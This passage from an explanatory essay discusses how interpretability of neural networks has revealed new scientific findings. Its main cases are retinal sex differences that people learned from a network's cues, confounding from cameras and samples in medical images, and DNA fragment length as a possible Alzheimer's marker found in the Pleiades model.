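The retina is a clearer case of a network doing something experts couldn't. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell men from women in photographs of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated the result, but a separate network has since reached 0.93.

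In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) set out to learn what such a network uses and teach it to people. Telling a patient's sex from an image has no medical value, since clinics already know it. They chose this task because nearly every collection of medical images includes sex as a label.

The researchers trained their own network on 3,306 photographs. With so few images, it performed much worse than Google's, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They used saliency maps to highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the output. These were the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and, to some extent, the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). Saliency maps don't show which features of those regions matter, so the researchers also used feature visualisation to turn real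 photographs into more "male" or more "female" versions. The male versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

Delavari and colleagues used these pictures only as a source of ideas, the use that the criticism of feature visualisation did not undermine. They wrote 14 measurable hypotheses, tested them on 100 new photographs, and retested the successful ones on 400 others. The table gives the difference between the male and female averages in standard deviations.

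| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
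| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc (darker in men) | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Four other hypotheses failed in the first round: that men have a brighter optic disc, a sharper disc edge, and more vessel coverage in each of the two quarters on the nose side. The last of the 14 hypotheses, about vessel coverage around the fovea, passed the usual threshold in the first round but is missing from the second-round results.

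Every difference shrank in the larger set. Results selected from a small sample often shrink this way, because chance tends to have exaggerated the ones that pass. Without the second round, the team would have taught people several differences that probably don't exist.

### What the participants learned

The team tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one man's retina and one woman's and had to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs without feedback, then had a lesson of about 15 minutes. During the lesson they read descriptions of the differences, looked at illustrations and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Then they took the test again.

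| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and made a clear gain, so people can learn to do this. A network's AUC is the share of such pairs it would get right, so the participants' scores can be compared directly with it. The participants came close to the small network that inspired the lesson but remained far below Google's network, which scored 97%. The ophthalmologists' years of practice gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long experience. Beginners in that study matched professionals after being told what to look for.

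It is less clear that the five confirmed differences explain the gain. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes and the averages are d standard deviations apart, someone who measures it perfectly and always picks the more male-looking value will be right with probability

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the number of branching points, with d = 0.30, this is only 58%. If all five measurements were independent, their combined d would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.55, which gives 65%. In fact they overlap a good deal, since a retina with more branches will usually have more branching points and a greater length of vessel, so the true limit is probably lower.

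The participants judged by eye and still scored 66%. The differences may have been larger in the test pictures than in the 400 photographs, or the participants may have picked up other cues while practising with feedback. A comparison group that practised on the same 50 pairs without the descriptions would help separate these explanations, but the study had none. The chess study also lacked this kind of comparison group.

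Researchers have also found such differences without inspecting a network. Delavari and colleagues cite earlier work by Yamashita and colleagues, who took about 40 measurements suggested by clinical knowledge and combined the useful ones to reach 77.9% accuracy, although they didn't correct for running so many tests. Most of what the best networks use is still unknown. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, describes the features behind the 97% figure as elusive.

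### Signs that come from the camera or the sample

A person can learn a sign perfectly and improve at a task even if the sign has nothing to do with the body. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of male and female patients, and photographs 70% of the men and 30% of the women with a newer, sharper camera. Someone who learns to answer "male" for every sharp photograph will be right 70% of the time there, but 50% of the time at a hospital with one camera. A test on new photographs from the first hospital would not reveal the problem.

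The cancer study contains a possible example of this. Pathologists described the ten groups of patches that best accounted for the survival network's scores, including one of "out of focus regions" with mostly low-grade tumour. Patients with more of these patches had lower risk scores. The low-grade tumour may explain that, but so might the blur, which comes from the slide or the scanner. Wulczyn and colleagues took all their slides from one Austrian archive and scanned them with one model of scanner.

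The Italian study makes it less likely that the link between the tumor adipose feature and survival is an artifact of one hospital or scanner, because it used a different hospital in a different country and its pathologists looked at glass slides. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Fat lies mostly in the outer layers around the bowel, so cancer next to fat could be cancer that has grown deep. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by looking only at tumors in the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival. Obesity and differences in treatment may also contribute to the link.

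The retinal study is more open to confounding. Delavari and colleagues excluded diseased eyes and poor images, and the men and women in their two rounds of testing did not differ significantly in age. But the photographs for both rounds came from one hospital department in Vancouver, which had also supplied some of the training images. Sharper pictures show more fine vessels, so a difference in image quality could look like a difference in the number of branches. The researchers also had no information about ethnicity. A 2025 study by the same group, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, was better controlled, matching men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar.

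Networks trained on far more data have this weakness too. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network that Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained on about 176,000 British photographs. Its accuracy at telling sex fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Disease accounts for some of the drop, since they found that the network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes in the outside set but only 69.4% of those with a diseased fovea.

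### Fragments of DNA and Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case used methods closer to those of the circuits program, though it involved blood samples instead of images. Early in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its chemical marks. Another company, Prima Mente, had built Pleiades and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in blood.

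Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which of its features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on the chemical marks. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but Goodfire found no systematic attempt to apply it to Alzheimer's.

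The researchers then built a simple classifier without Pleiades, using 11 measurements of fragment length selected from 2,478 candidates with data from 81 people. On 25 people from a different study, its AUC was 0.78. A classifier built the same way from the chemical marks had an AUC of 0.55, and one built from estimates of which cells the DNA came from had an AUC of 0.54.

With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks, so the data don't firmly establish that fragment length works better. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a model of this kind, which is premature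 for a pilot study that nobody outside the project appears to have repeated. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

The idea is easy to understand, and a biologist can now test it without Pleiades. The pathologists in Monza could apply their feature by eye, but nobody can do that with this idea, because it depends on measuring the lengths of very many fragments.
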